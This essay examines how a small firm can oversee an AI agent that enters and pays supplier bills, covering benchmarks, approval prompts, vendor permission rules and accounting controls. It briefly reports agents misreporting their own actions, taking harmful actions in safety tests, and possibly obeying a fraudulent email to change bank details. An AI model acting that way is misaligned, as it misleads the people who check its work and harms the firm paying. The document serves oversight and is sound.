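Sometimes an agent is marked wrong because of an error in the test. Epoch AI judged that about 10% of the original OSWorld tasks had serious errors. One asked for rental cars available "from the 10th to the 11th", but the grading program also required a pickup and return time of noon, which was not in the instruction. In another, the expected answer was 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. An agent that scores 85% on such a test may be closer to the highest achievable score than it appears.

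Graders can also be too lenient. In one task, the agent had to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet, and the grader accepted any reduction, even one that left the text too small to read.

Two people independently worked through each OSWorld 2.0 task, and the researchers looked for correct answers that the grader rejected and wrong answers that it accepted. AI judges account for 11.53% of the total score, and ordinary programs check the rest. Some grading errors probably remain, but with strict completion at about a third, they could explain the gap only if graders were wrong about most of the failed tasks.

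### Harmful actions

An agent can also do damage while completing a task, for example by deleting a file it should have left alone. On OpenAI's internal safety test for computer use, where a lower score is better, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 9.5%. OpenAI ran all the models in the same basic setup, without the automatic review and confirmation rules that its products normally add.

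OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke bad behaviour. An agent entering ordinary bills will meet few situations like these, so the rate at which it would do harm in a firm's accounts is probably lower than 2.4%.

The ninefold drop is more informative and supports the claim that newer models take more care, but it could overstate the improvement. If OpenAI picked tasks on which its older models had misbehaved, those models would do unusually badly, and a new model would look better by comparison even if only slightly more careful overall. The test also measures harmful behaviour rather than ordinary accuracy, so an agent that mistakes one Northgate for the other might pass it and still pay the wrong company.

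### Different results on the same task

An average success rate can hide how much an agent varies from one run to the next. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of attempts. If it always succeeds at the same seven jobs in ten, the firm can learn which three to keep for its staff. But if every job has a 70% chance of success, one good result gives little assurance that the agent will do the same job correctly next time.

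Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* measures how reliably agents answer questions about spreadsheets and documents. An agent attempts each of 80 tasks five times, and a task counts as solved only if all five answers are correct. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 62.5%. It is evidently much steadier than an agent with an independent 70% chance of success on every attempt, which would solve only about 17% of the tasks (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

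Other models are less steady. Inkling 2 Mini was right on 71.0% of attempts, one of the highest averages. It solved at least 90% of the tasks at least once but can't have solved more than 62.5% of them every time, since no model did better than that. So on more than a quarter of the tasks, it was right on some attempts and wrong on others. A firm that chose its agent by average score could end up with one this inconsistent.

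The benchmark doesn't test work through the screen, but the browser tests show a related problem. In those tests, between 29% and 54% of the points lost by four of the models were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt. Running the agent twice and comparing the results would catch many errors, but it would miss errors on these items if the agent gave the same wrong answer both times.

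### From simple skills to business workflows

Skill at single actions hasn't always carried over to whole jobs. In 2025 the automation company UiPath published UI-CUBE, a test with simple interactions and complex business workflows. The five models it evaluated succeeded on 67% to 85% of the simple tasks and 9% to 19% of the complex ones. People new to the software also did worse on the complex tasks, but their score fell only from 97.9% to 61.2%.

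Those models are long out of date, and newer ones are much better at business workflows. On AutomationBench, which tests these workflows in online software, OpenAI reports 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) gives Anthropic's November figures of 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. These scores are still far below 98%. OpenAI lists the test under professional work, separately from computer use, so the scores may measure judgement more than the ability to read screens. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in July that finance was also the hardest area, where agents met about half as large a share of objectives as in customer support and operations.

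Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) goes further, arguing that agents do well on tests by avoiding the interface and that larger models won't fix this. The screenshot-only office tasks are good evidence against that, because the agents had no way around the interface. Steelman Labs also cited 20.6% as the best completion rate on OSWorld 2.0, but newer models passed it within months.

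### When checking costs more than it saves

The economic part of the argument is easy to write down. Let *e* be the chance that a bill contains an error, *d* the share of errors that a reviewer catches, *L* the cost of an error that nobody catches and *c* the cost of checking one bill. Checking pays for itself when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check takes two minutes of someone's time, worth $1, and catches 80% of errors. These numbers are illustrative, but $1 is a lot compared with the cost of the agent. An attempt by GPT-6.1 Terra at one of the office tasks cost Artificial Analysis about $0.17.

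| Uncaught error | Cost | Checking pays if errors affect more than |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong category on a draft bill, corrected later | $20 | 1 bill in 16 |
| $1,240.50 paid to the wrong company and never recovered | $1,240.50 | 1 bill in about 1,000 |

This view already looks plausible for drafts. A leading agent may well make fewer than one error in 16 simple bills, in which case reading every draft would waste money. The agent would have to be about 60 times more reliable before reviewing every payment also wasted money.

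The firm also has to know its error rate, which it can't learn without checking some of the work. If errors on different bills are independent, it would need to check about 47 bills in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 16. At 15 bills a month, that takes a little over three months. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 bills in a row without an error. That would take more than 16 years, and the firm would probably replace the model many times before then.

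Laboratories and testing companies can run thousands of tasks far sooner than the firm can, so it could rely on their results instead. It would then be assuming that an error rate measured on other software, with other suppliers, also applies to its own books.

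## The case for human approval before consequential steps

On this view, even if a firm decides that its agent is good enough to save draft bills unsupervised, it should make the agent stop before "Save and pay" so that a person can check the payment, which is hard to undo.

Under the earlier cost formula, a check before the payment saves *e* × *d* × *L* on average (chance of an error × share caught × loss). If the firm can recover a share *r* of the loss, an equally careful check afterwards saves only *r* × *e* × *d* × *L*. Suppose one payment in 500 goes to the wrong company, the reviewer catches 80% of these and the firm usually recovers a quarter of the money. On a $1,240.50 bill, checking beforehand saves about $1.98 and checking afterwards about $0.50. If a check costs $1, only the early one is worth doing. Errors in a draft can be almost fully undone, so *r* is close to 1 and the firm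 can check whenever it is convenient.

OpenAI applied a similar test to its early agent, Operator. According to the *Operator System Card*, the company sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse that harm. One example is an agent that buys the wrong pair of shoes.

### Forms of approval

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, combines most of the forms of approval now in use. One AI model, the orchestrator, divides a task among several agents, including one that operates a web browser (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). The orchestrator can also assign a step to the user.

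The user first sees a plan in ordinary language, which they can edit or ask to have changed. The agents do nothing until the user accepts it, and if the orchestrator later needs a new plan, it has to ask for approval again. For the Northgate bill, the plan might end with pressing "Save and pay", and the owner could change that to "Save draft". Reviewing the plan lets the user catch a misunderstood instruction before the agent has done any work. But the agent can still select Northgate Supply Co. when the plan names Northgate Supplies.

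Approving single actions can catch such later mistakes. Magentic-UI's developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Scrolling is never irreversible, so the agent does it without asking. Uploading a file always is, so the user gets a prompt. Clicking a button may be, so another AI model looks at the proposed click and decides whether to ask. "Save draft" and "Save and pay" are both button clicks, so whether the owner gets a chance to stop the payment depends on that model's judgement. A check like this could also miss a misclick if it relies on the agent's description, because an agent that aims at "Save draft" and hits "Save and pay" would describe a harmless action.

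The user can also pause the agent, work in the same browser and then hand control back. This suits steps that the agent can't or shouldn't do, such as entering card details or solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It is the strictest form of control, since a person makes the final click. Google shows developers how to build a similar handover, in which the agent gives a reason for returning control to the user.

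Sometimes the agent asks a question instead. Magentic-UI does this before planning if the instruction is unclear, and during the work if its other agents have failed. Mozannar and colleagues wanted to interrupt the user as little as possible, but they had no clear signal for when to ask, so they arrived at this rule by trying out the system. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks when the answer could change the outcome. If nobody replies, the model makes sensible assumptions on minor points and waits on consequential ones. An agent that sees both Northgates can ask which one the firm means, but if only Northgate Supply Co. is visible in the list, it may not notice the ambiguity.

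A planned checkpoint is a pause at a point chosen in advance, such as after every fifth bill, so that a person can inspect the work so far. These checkpoints seem to be less common. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, tried tasks on nine agent systems and found that most ran from start to finish. Some paused, but only when they couldn't continue, for instance because they lacked login details.

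Magentic-UI also lets the user check the work at the end by looking through the actions behind each step or asking follow-up questions. It can save a plan for reuse, which would suit a task like paying a monthly bill, and it can run several tasks at once, marking those that need the user's input. Mozannar and colleagues think the main limit on running many agents is people's ability to oversee them. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that people missed small but important errors even with these features.

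### The laboratories' current rules

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all restrict payments by agents, but to different degrees. The OpenAI and Google rules below are guidance for developers who build their own agents, while Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* covers a finished product that operates a web browser.

| | Payments | Messages to other people | Deleting data |
|---|---|---|---|
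| OpenAI | Ask immediately before | Ask immediately before | Ask immediately before |
| Google | Fill everything in, then ask before the last click | Write the message, then ask before sending | Built-in policy, which developers can switch off |
| Claude in Chrome | Prohibited | Depends on the approval mode | Permanent deletion prohibited |

OpenAI lets the user's original instruction count as permission for some actions, such as uploading a file or logging in to a site the user asked to visit. The agent should still ask just before making a payment, even if the user has written "pay this bill". For a few actions, including the last step of changing a password, OpenAI requires the user to take over. It also treats typing sensitive data into a form as sending it, so an agent would need permission before typing in a supplier's bank details, unless the user had already approved that specific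 use.

OpenAI tells developers to enforce these rules in the software around the model as well as in the model's instructions. If the agent requests several actions at once, the software should stop before the first one that needs approval. For scripts, the developer has to build the permission check into the functions the script uses.

Google's system can mark each proposed action as allowed, needing confirmation or blocked. Google also offers developers a sample instruction for the agent to ask for confirmation before actions such as making payments, logging in to accounts, downloading files and accessing financial records. A bookkeeping agent may do all of these for a single bill, so a firm that copied the whole sample could get a lot of confirmation requests.

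Claude in Chrome has three modes. In manual mode, Claude proposes a plan that lists the websites it will use. Once the user approves the plan, Claude still asks before sensitive actions such as downloading a file. According to a version of the guide, manual mode in the side panel of Anthropic's Cowork app has no plan, and Claude asks before each action. In automatic mode, which Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives as the side panel's default, Claude screens its own actions and asks only when it judges that it needs to. In the third mode, Claude doesn't ask and nothing checks its actions automatically.

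Claude in Chrome is not allowed to make purchases or financial transactions in any of its three modes. A firm can therefore have it prepare the Northgate bill, but a person has to press "Save and pay". The rule still depends on Claude recognising that a button makes a payment. Anthropic advises users to stay close and review the work when money is involved, and OpenAI tells users of its Codex agent to be present for payment steps.

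### What a useful prompt shows

A prompt that reads only "Allow click?" gives the owner almost nothing to check. The prompt in one of OpenAI's code samples has a similar weakness. It prints the script the agent has written and asks the user to type "yes", but few shop owners could tell from a page of Python code which Northgate was about to receive their money. OpenAI calls this a conservative demonstration and tells developers that a real product needs rules for specific actions.

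A useful prompt for the Northgate bill would show a picture of the supplier's document next to the values now in the form. In this example, the agent has chosen the wrong supplier:

| | Supplier's document | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Northgate Supplies | Northgate Supply Co. |
| Payee's bank account | Ends in 4471 | Ends in 8820 |
| Amount | $1,240.50 | $1,240.50 |
| Invoice date | 3 November | 3 November |
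| Due date | 3 December | 3 December |
| Category | Not stated | Supplies |
| Pay from | Not stated | Main business account |

Under the table, the prompt would describe the effect: "This will send $1,240.50 today and mark the bill as paid. You may not be able to get the money back." The owner could then approve the payment, correct the form or save a draft. The account numbers make the mismatch obvious even if the owner overlooks the names. The table includes the category so that the owner can judge it.

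OpenAI's rules require a prompt to explain the action, the risk and how the agent will use the data. For sensitive data, the prompt must also name the recipient and give the reason for sharing it. But the rules don't require a comparison with the source document, which would reveal the wrong Northgate.

The values in the right-hand column should come from the form itself, because the agent's own account may be wrong. In a preliminary study by Zhou, Roy and colleagues, the most frequent error was a mismatch between what the agent listed and what it did. One agent reported clicking 4 July as a trip's start date, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

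The left-hand column has a similar problem. If the agent reads the bill as $1,420.50 and types that into the form, a comparison based on its own reading will show two matching amounts even if it misread the bill. The owner needs to see the document itself, not just the agent's transcription. Zhou, Roy and colleagues also had agents copy invoices into a spreadsheet, and some of the values didn't match the invoices.

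The page can change between the approval and the click. Just before clicking, one of OpenAI's sample programs checks again that the button is still in the approved place. Another fills in a fictional booking, asks for approval, submits the booking and then checks the saved fields. Before paying the Northgate bill, the software could compare the payee and amount with the approved values again.

### How often to check

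A prompt before payment doesn't settle how often someone should check the work leading up to it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues treat this as a question of time. In the preliminary study, eight people each supervised agents on five tasks, and they mostly followed the same pattern:

1. **Confirmation.** The person compares the result with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnosis.** If it looks wrong, they go through the steps from the beginning to find the first error.
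3. **Correction.** They tell the agent how to fix it.
4. **Redo.** The agent repeats that step and everything after it.

The researchers turned this pattern into a model that finds the fastest schedule of checks. Suppose a person has verified the work up to step *i* and will next check it after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end of the task is:

```
T(i, j) = confirm
        + P(no error in steps i+1 to j) × R(j)
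        + the sum, for m = i+1 to j, of
            P(first error is at step m)
            × [ (m − i) × diagnose + correct
                + (j − m + 1) × redo + R(m − 1) ]
```

Here *confirm* is the time one check takes, *diagnose* is the time to inspect one past step, *correct* is the time to explain the fix, and *redo* is the time the agent takes to repeat one step. *R*(*k*) is the shortest expected time to finish the task once the work is known to be right up to step *k*. If every step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no error after step *i* and up to step *j* is *p*ʲ⁻ⁱ, and the chance that the first error is at step *m* is *p*ᵐ⁻ⁱ⁻¹ × (1 − *p*). In the full model, each step can have its own success rate and times. A program works backwards from the last step to find the best next check from each point.

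Each extra check adds one confirmation. A longer gap between checks means that an error leaves more steps to search and redo. The paper's values for an image-editing task illustrate the trade-off. The task has 12 steps, each with a 91% chance of success. A check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a past step takes 3 and redoing a step takes 10. With checks at regular intervals, and without counting the agent's first run or the time to explain corrections, the formula gives:

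| Check after every | Planned checks | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 12 | 147 seconds |
| 2 steps | 6 | 95 seconds |
| 3 steps | 4 | 82 seconds |
| 4 steps | 3 | 80 seconds |
| 6 steps | 2 | 84 seconds |
| 12 steps (end only) | 1 | 116 seconds |

Checking every step takes a person at least 120 seconds, most of it spent confirming steps that were right. Someone who checks only at the end has a 68% chance of finding that something went wrong (1 − 0.91¹² ≈ 0.68), and may then have to search and redo most of the task. Checking every three to six steps works about equally well here, so a firm wouldn't need to find the exact optimum.

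The best interval depends heavily on the agent's accuracy. In the model, for a 16-step version of this task, it is best to check nearly every step if the success rate per step is 70% or lower, and only once at the end if it is 99%. An agent that enters most 20-step bills correctly probably has a rate close to 99% or above. Considering time alone, the firm should then check each bill once, after the agent finishes the form. If the last step is a payment, the check has to come just before the payment.

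That last rule doesn't follow from the model, because the model counts only time. Under it, a payment to the wrong company is just a step that the agent can redo in a few seconds. Zhou, Roy and colleagues suggest that future versions include money and risk, and that high-stakes actions have mandatory checkpoints however accurate the agent seems. Their model also assumes that one error makes all later steps wrong and that a person can clearly tell right output from wrong. The second assumption doesn't hold for a supplier bill whose category is debatable.

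### An experiment with 48 people

Zhou, Roy and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. They did each kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The researchers planted an error at the same point in both runs.

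Intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Runs with an early error were about 29% faster and those with an error in the middle about 2% faster, but those with a late error were 4.5% slower. For a pile of bills, this suggests checking the first one or two before the agent continues, especially since a wrong supplier can carry over from one bill to the next.

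The saving could be smaller in ordinary work, because the paired runs all contained an error, and extra checks only add time to a run without one. The agent's work took 78% of the total time, and people spent the rest on confirmation and diagnosis, so much of the saving was a shorter wait. An owner who serves customers while the agent works may care more about the number of interruptions.

The experiment also doesn't show whether intermediate checks leave fewer errors undetected, because the researchers reported completion times and preferences but no rate of missed errors for either method. They assumed in their model that a person who checks a wrong result will notice that it's wrong. In the preliminary study, people failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 trials. Two of these involved hotel choices that were arguably acceptable. In the other three, from the cooking game, people saw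 that the result was wrong but couldn't find the first mistake.

Most participants (83%) thought intermediate checks helped prevent harmful errors, but this is their opinion rather than a measured effect. Each intermediate check took 38% less time than a single check at the end. The researchers attribute this to people having fewer steps to consider, which could make errors easier to see. People may also have checked less carefully, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

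### Approval by habit

The main objection to approval prompts is that people who see many of them will start approving them without reading. Approving every action in a month's bills would mean about 300 prompts. Nearly all would be for harmless clicks, and the one for paying the wrong Northgate might look much like the rest. Prompts also delay the agent. If it needs approval at 11 p.m., it may do nothing more until morning.

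Supporters of approval can reply that this is a reason to reduce the number of prompts, not to remove them. If the agent asks only before payments, the owner gets 15 prompts a month. OpenAI recommends that the agent do as much safe work as it can before asking, and that it combine several imminent, well-defined actions into one request. The agent could prepare all 15 bills overnight and present them together in the morning. The owner would then answer one prompt but still have 15 payments to read, so combining them reduces interruptions more than it reduces checking. Some products also give part of the review to an AI, as Anthropic's automatic mode does.

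The reply works only if the firm correctly identifies which actions are consequential. "Save and pay" is an obvious one. Changing Northgate's bank details is less obvious, because no money moves and anyone who notices a mistake can fix it in a minute. But if nobody notices, next month's payment will go to the wrong account. The payment prompt may not catch the mistake if it compares the account only with the firm's own altered record. Google's sample instruction sensibly requires confirmation before the agent changes a bank account number.

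Broad permissions can also remove prompts the firm meant to keep. Claude in Chrome has an option to "always allow" actions on a site. If the owner chooses this for the accounting program, Claude will still ask before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorisation, but it can make many other changes without asking.

Even well-chosen approval prompts leave ordinary records unchecked. If the agent saves a draft bill with the wrong invoice date, no prompt appears. The bill may later go into a tax return that the firm has to approve, but the prompt for the return would probably show the totals and not the date on one bill. The firm needs another way to find errors like this.

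## The case for checking results against independent records

Bookkeepers and auditors compare changes in the accounts with records made by someone other than the person who entered them. They rarely watch a bill being entered. A firm with an AI agent can likewise check the month's 15 entries against the suppliers' documents, the bank statement and other outside records, without reviewing the 300 or so steps behind them. Such checks also cover draft bills, which approval prompts miss.

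Support for this view comes from professional practice rather than from experiments with computer-use agents. That practice developed mostly to catch people's mistakes and fraud.

### Why the source of a record matters

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, tells them how to judge evidence in *AS 1105*. Under this standard, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and original documents are better than copies. Auditors should also trust evidence they obtain themselves more than evidence they receive indirectly.

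The standard also explains that watching isn't enough, because observation is evidence only about the moment it takes place, and people may work differently when someone is looking. Asking employees isn't enough on its own either. An agent's message that it has entered the Northgate bill is much like an employee's answer, so the owner needs other evidence to support it. Collecting more of the same evidence doesn't make up for poor quality. If the agent misread $1,240.50 as $1,420.50, twenty screenshots of the form will all show $1,420.50.

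COSO, a committee of five accounting and finance associations, publishes a widely used framework for internal control. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) advises companies to treat an AI system's output as a claim that needs evidence. When the system matches entries to documents, the company is relying on the AI if a manager approves the entries from the system's output alone, but not if a person repeats the matching for all or a sample of them.

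An outside record loses some of its independence when it passes through the agent. Auditors face a similar problem when a company gives them electronic records that it received from someone else. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the PCAOB (2025) requires auditors to find out where such records came from and to test either whether the company changed them or its controls over them. Similarly, the owner of a small firm should log in to the bank instead of reading a statement that the agent downloaded and summarised. The PCAOB's *Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* includes the example of a company that stores suppliers' PDF invoices exactly as they arrive. A small firm could do this by keeping them in a folder that the agent can read but not change.

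Large organisations also check results when they can't fully trust the process that produced them. The US Congress's audit office, GAO, reported in 2026 that the tax agency, the IRS, had weak controls over its information systems. The IRS had limited the possible effects of these weaknesses mainly through extra checks to detect errors in its financial statements. Under its new plan for passing an audit, the Defense Department likewise looks for evidence that supports large account balances instead of relying on internal controls to produce reliable data. GAO called the department's renewed focus encouraging but had questions about the approach.

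### What each check catches

Suppose the agent makes one of three mistakes with the Northgate bill: it enters $1,420.50, chooses Northgate Supply Co., or files goods for resale under "Supplies". It then pays the bill as entered.

| Check | Wrong amount | Wrong supplier | Wrong category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count and dollar total of the bills | Yes | No | No |
| Order and delivery note | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
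| Saved record, reopened and compared with the supplier's bill | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Bank statement, compared with the list of approved bills | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supplier's monthly statement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Last month's figures | If the error is large | Rarely | Sometimes |

"Yes" means a careful reader could find the error. The owner can use the totals, the order and the reopened record while the bill is still a draft. The bank statement shows a wrong payment only after the money has left the account.

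### Control totals

A control total is a count or sum that someone works out before the work starts and compares with the result afterwards. The owner might add up the 15 bills and write down "15 bills, $18,364.20". If the agent enters Northgate's bill as $1,420.50 instead of $1,240.50, the new entries will come to $18,544.20. The $180 difference also suggests that two digits were swapped, because swapping neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, and 180 is 9 × 20.

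A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong compares several kinds of total. A count reveals a missing or extra bill but not a wrong amount, while a dollar total can reveal both. Neither changes if the agent picks the wrong supplier, but a hash total does. A hash total is a sum with no meaning of its own, such as the sum of the supplier numbers on all the bills. If Northgate Supplies is supplier 1047 and Northgate Supply Co. is supplier 1082, filing a Northgate Supplies bill under Northgate Supply Co. makes the sum 35 too high. But if the agent files one bill from each Northgate under the other, the errors cancel out and all three totals will be right.

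The owner has to take the totals from the documents, ideally when they arrive, because totals that the agent adds up will include its own misreadings. US bank transfer files illustrate the problem. Each batch ends with the number of entries, their dollar total and a hash of the receiving banks' identification numbers, according to Personify's software help page *Company/Batch Control Record Format*. Because these totals describe the transfers already in the file, they can show that an entry later went missing or changed, but not that the agent had chosen the wrong supplier beforehand.

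The textbook also describes sequence checks, which look for gaps and duplicates in numbered documents. Suppliers' invoice numbers don't work for this because each supplier has its own series. The owner can instead number the bills from 1 to 15 as they arrive.

### Orders, deliveries and saved records

Matching means comparing the bill with the order and the delivery note. It can show that the supplier's bill is wrong, which a control total can't. Suppose the firm ordered 50 boxes of paper from Northgate Supplies at $24.81 each, which comes to $1,240.50. If only 48 boxes arrived, the firm should question the bill, because those boxes cost $1,190.88. The order may also state that the paper is for resale, which would expose the wrong category. However, rent, electricity and subscriptions usually have no order or delivery note.

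A read-back tests what the software stored. Someone leaves the form, finds the bill in the list of saved records and reopens it, which exposes a false "Saved" message. The reviewer should compare the reopened record with the supplier's document, because comparing it with what the agent typed shows only whether the software saved the entry correctly. A person or a different program should make the comparison, since the same agent might misread the document twice. Software can run some read-backs automatically, as the next section explains.

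The textbook calls such a detailed comparison one-for-one checking and recommends it only for small numbers of high-value items, because it is expensive. At two minutes a bill, checking all 15 would take the owner half an hour a month, which many firms could spare.

### Bank and supplier statements

Reconciliation means comparing two records from separate sources and explaining every difference. The Universities of Wisconsin's *Simple Internal Control Checklist for Small Business Owners* (2025) recommends reviewing bank statements and reconciling accounts monthly. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, gives similar advice in *Internal financial controls for charities* (2024) and recommends that a second person review the result. Some differences are harmless. As the bookkeeping company SparkReceipt explains, the books show a payment immediately, while the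 bank may take days to settle it.

A basic reconciliation of the books against the bank's records finds cases where the two differ, such as a bill that the agent paid twice but recorded once, or a payment in the books that the bank never made. It misses errors that appear in both. If the agent records and pays $1,240.50 for a $1,420.50 bill from Northgate Supply Co., the books and the bank still agree.

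To find a wrong payee, someone has to compare the statement with the bills the firm meant to pay. The Minnesota Office of the State Auditor's *Small Entities* recommends that small public bodies have someone who doesn't write the checks compare the bank statement and check images each month with the list of claims the board or council approved. If the firm's approved list includes "Northgate Supplies, $1,240.50", the comparison would reveal a wrong amount or a wrong company.

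Many suppliers also send a monthly statement of what a customer has bought, paid and still owes. If the agent filed the bill under Northgate Supply Co., the statement from Northgate Supplies will show $1,240.50 outstanding, while the firm's books show nothing owing. The statement can also show a bill that nobody entered. The supplier's statement is especially useful if someone has changed Northgate's bank details, because the books and the bank statement may both name the right company even though the money went elsewhere.

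Auditors use a related procedure called confirmation, in which an outside party replies to them directly in writing. The supplier's statement should likewise go straight to the owner. If a supplier doesn't send one, the owner can ask for it.

### Comparison with last month

Auditors also look for figures that don't fit the pattern they expect, and investigate them. Suppose the firm usually spends about $300 a month on supplies, but this month's figure is $1,540.50. The owner looks into the increase and finds that the figure includes the paper bought for resale.

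Comparing a month's spending with the previous month's takes only a few minutes and is one of the few checks that can reveal a wrong category. But it isn't very sensitive. An extra $180 in a month's spending of about $18,000 would look normal. If the agent files paper for resale under "Supplies" every month, the comparison may also look normal, because last month's figure contains the same error.

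Comparing spending by category works better than comparing totals. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards* states that analyzing a government budget by type of spending is normally more precise than analyzing the total.

### Why balanced books can still be wrong

Accounting software normally records every transaction as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another. The books balance when total debits equal total credits. The paper for resale should go into stock, but the agent chose "Supplies":

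| | Correct entry | Agent's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Debit | Stock: $1,240.50 | Supplies: $1,240.50 |
| Credit | Owed to suppliers: $1,240.50 | Owed to suppliers: $1,240.50 |

Both entries balance. When the firm pays the bill, the software reduces both the amount owed and the bank balance by $1,240.50, so the books still balance. They also agree with the bank statement and with Northgate's statement.

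The profit is still wrong. Stock is an asset until the firm sells it, but the agent recorded the paper as an immediate expense. If the true profit for the month is $5,000 and the firm hasn't sold any of the paper, the books will show $3,759.50. To find the error, the owner has to read the entries in each category.

### Separation of duties with one or two people

Separation of duties is the rule that whoever enters a transaction can't also approve or pay it. *Segregation of Duties* (Office of the Washington State Auditor, 2019) adapts the rule for small local governments, including those with a single accounting clerk. The clerk processes invoices and prepares checks. An overseer reviews the supporting documents, approves the invoices and signs the checks. The clerk can prepare the bank reconciliation, but the overseer reviews it and gets the records directly from the bank.

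A small firm can give the agent a narrower version of the clerk's job:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Enter the bill as a draft | Agent |
| Add suppliers or change their bank details | Owner or employee |
| Compare the draft with the documents and release the payment | Owner |
| Read the bank statement | Outside bookkeeper, or the owner |

Ideally, someone who didn't release the payments should read the bank statement, because an owner who has mistaken one Northgate for the other could easily do it again. In a firm with no other staff, an outside bookkeeper can do this. The Office of the Washington State Auditor also suggests that neighbouring governments trade oversight duties, though business owners may not want to show each other their bank statements. If a charity can't fully split its duties, the Charity Commission advises all trustees to review transaction reports. Stewardship,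 a UK charity, adds that a trustee other than the treasurer should be able to log in to the bank account.

The supplier list needs its own protection. The Office of the Washington State Auditor warns that a clerk who can both process payments and edit the list could redirect a supplier's money to their own account. When there are two clerks, the office's guide has one process invoices and the other edit the supplier list. An AI agent could also change a supplier's bank details, either by mistake or because it followed instructions in a fraudulent email.

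Assigning these roles on paper does little if the agent's login still allows it to do everything. The firm should give the agent its own login, with permission to create drafts but not to release payments. Some accounting programs can't restrict users this finely, but the bank may offer dual authorisation, in which one user creates a payment and another approves it. Some banks also let a customer restrict payments to accounts it has already authorised. This would block a payment to a new account, but not one to Northgate Supply Co. if the firm already pays that company.

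A second agent is a weaker approver, because two copies of the same model may make the same mistake. COSO also recommends that whoever can change an AI system's settings shouldn't have the authority to approve its output. An owner who works alone can't follow that advice without outside help.

### How many bills to sample

A firm that doesn't want to check every bill can check a random sample and use the result to put an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose a share *r* of bills contain an error. The chance that one random bill is correct is 1 − *r*, and the chance that *n* random bills are all correct is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If the owner checks *n* bills and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below *r* when

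(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, the owner needs to check 59 bills and find no errors. This means that if the true rate were 5% or more, a sample of 59 would contain no errors at most about one time in twenty (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). A sample of 58 is just too small (0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051). For a rate of 1%, the owner needs 299 bills. Dividing 3 by the rate gives nearly the same answers.

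The formula assumes a very large supply of bills. In a small batch, each correct bill that the owner sets aside leaves a higher share of errors among the rest, so a smaller sample is enough. If a batch of *N* bills contains *D* errors, the chance that a sample of *n* misses all of them is

C(*N* − *D*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a batch of 200, slightly more than the firm's bills for a year, the correction makes a large difference at low error rates:

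| Error rate to rule out | Sample from a very large supply | Sample from 200 bills |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 27 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 51 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 155 |

The smaller samples support a conclusion only about those 200 bills. To estimate how the agent will perform on future bills, the owner needs the larger samples and has to assume that the agent, the software and the kinds of bills stay the same.

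Sampling saves almost no work for a single month. One error in 15 bills is already a rate of 6.7%, and a sample of 14 would include the bill with the error only 93% of the time. The owner would have to check all 15 to be at least 95% sure of including it.

The sample has to be random. An owner who picks the first 59 bills of the year could miss a run of errors in the autumn, but a random sample works even when errors cluster. Auditors may also pick large, unusual or risky items on purpose. This is a sensible way to look for costly mistakes, but the PCAOB warns that auditors can't project the results to the other items.

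The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices every error in the sample. If they notice only 80%, they need 74 bills instead of 59 to rule out an error rate of 5%. If they check 59 bills and find one error, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 7.8%. They should then look for other bills with the same cause, such as every bill from either Northgate.

A sample that gives a good estimate of the error rate can easily miss a particular error. If one bill in a batch of 200 went to the wrong Northgate, a random sample of 59 has a 59 ÷ 200 = 29.5% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, the owner would have to check 190 bills. Sampling can therefore help a firm decide how far to trust its agent with drafts, but it gives little protection against a single large payment made in error. When a batch contains only a few large items, auditors may check all of them, and a firm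 can do the same with its largest payments.

### Checks that come too late

If the agent wrongly pays Northgate Supply Co. on 3 November, a monthly review may not reveal the mistake until the 30th. Northgate may be slow to return the money, or may refuse. GAO tells government managers to consider preventive controls first, because these are generally the most cost-efficient. It also points out that the value of a check after the event depends on how quickly the error is corrected.

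Supporters of independent checks can reply that a firm can make time for them. If the agent only saves drafts, the owner can compare totals, match the order and reopen the record before any money moves. The firm can also delay payment. Northgate's bill is due on 3 December, so scheduling the payment for 1 December would give the firm nearly four weeks to find the error and cancel. The firm might lose a discount for early payment, and the delay achieves nothing if nobody checks during that time.

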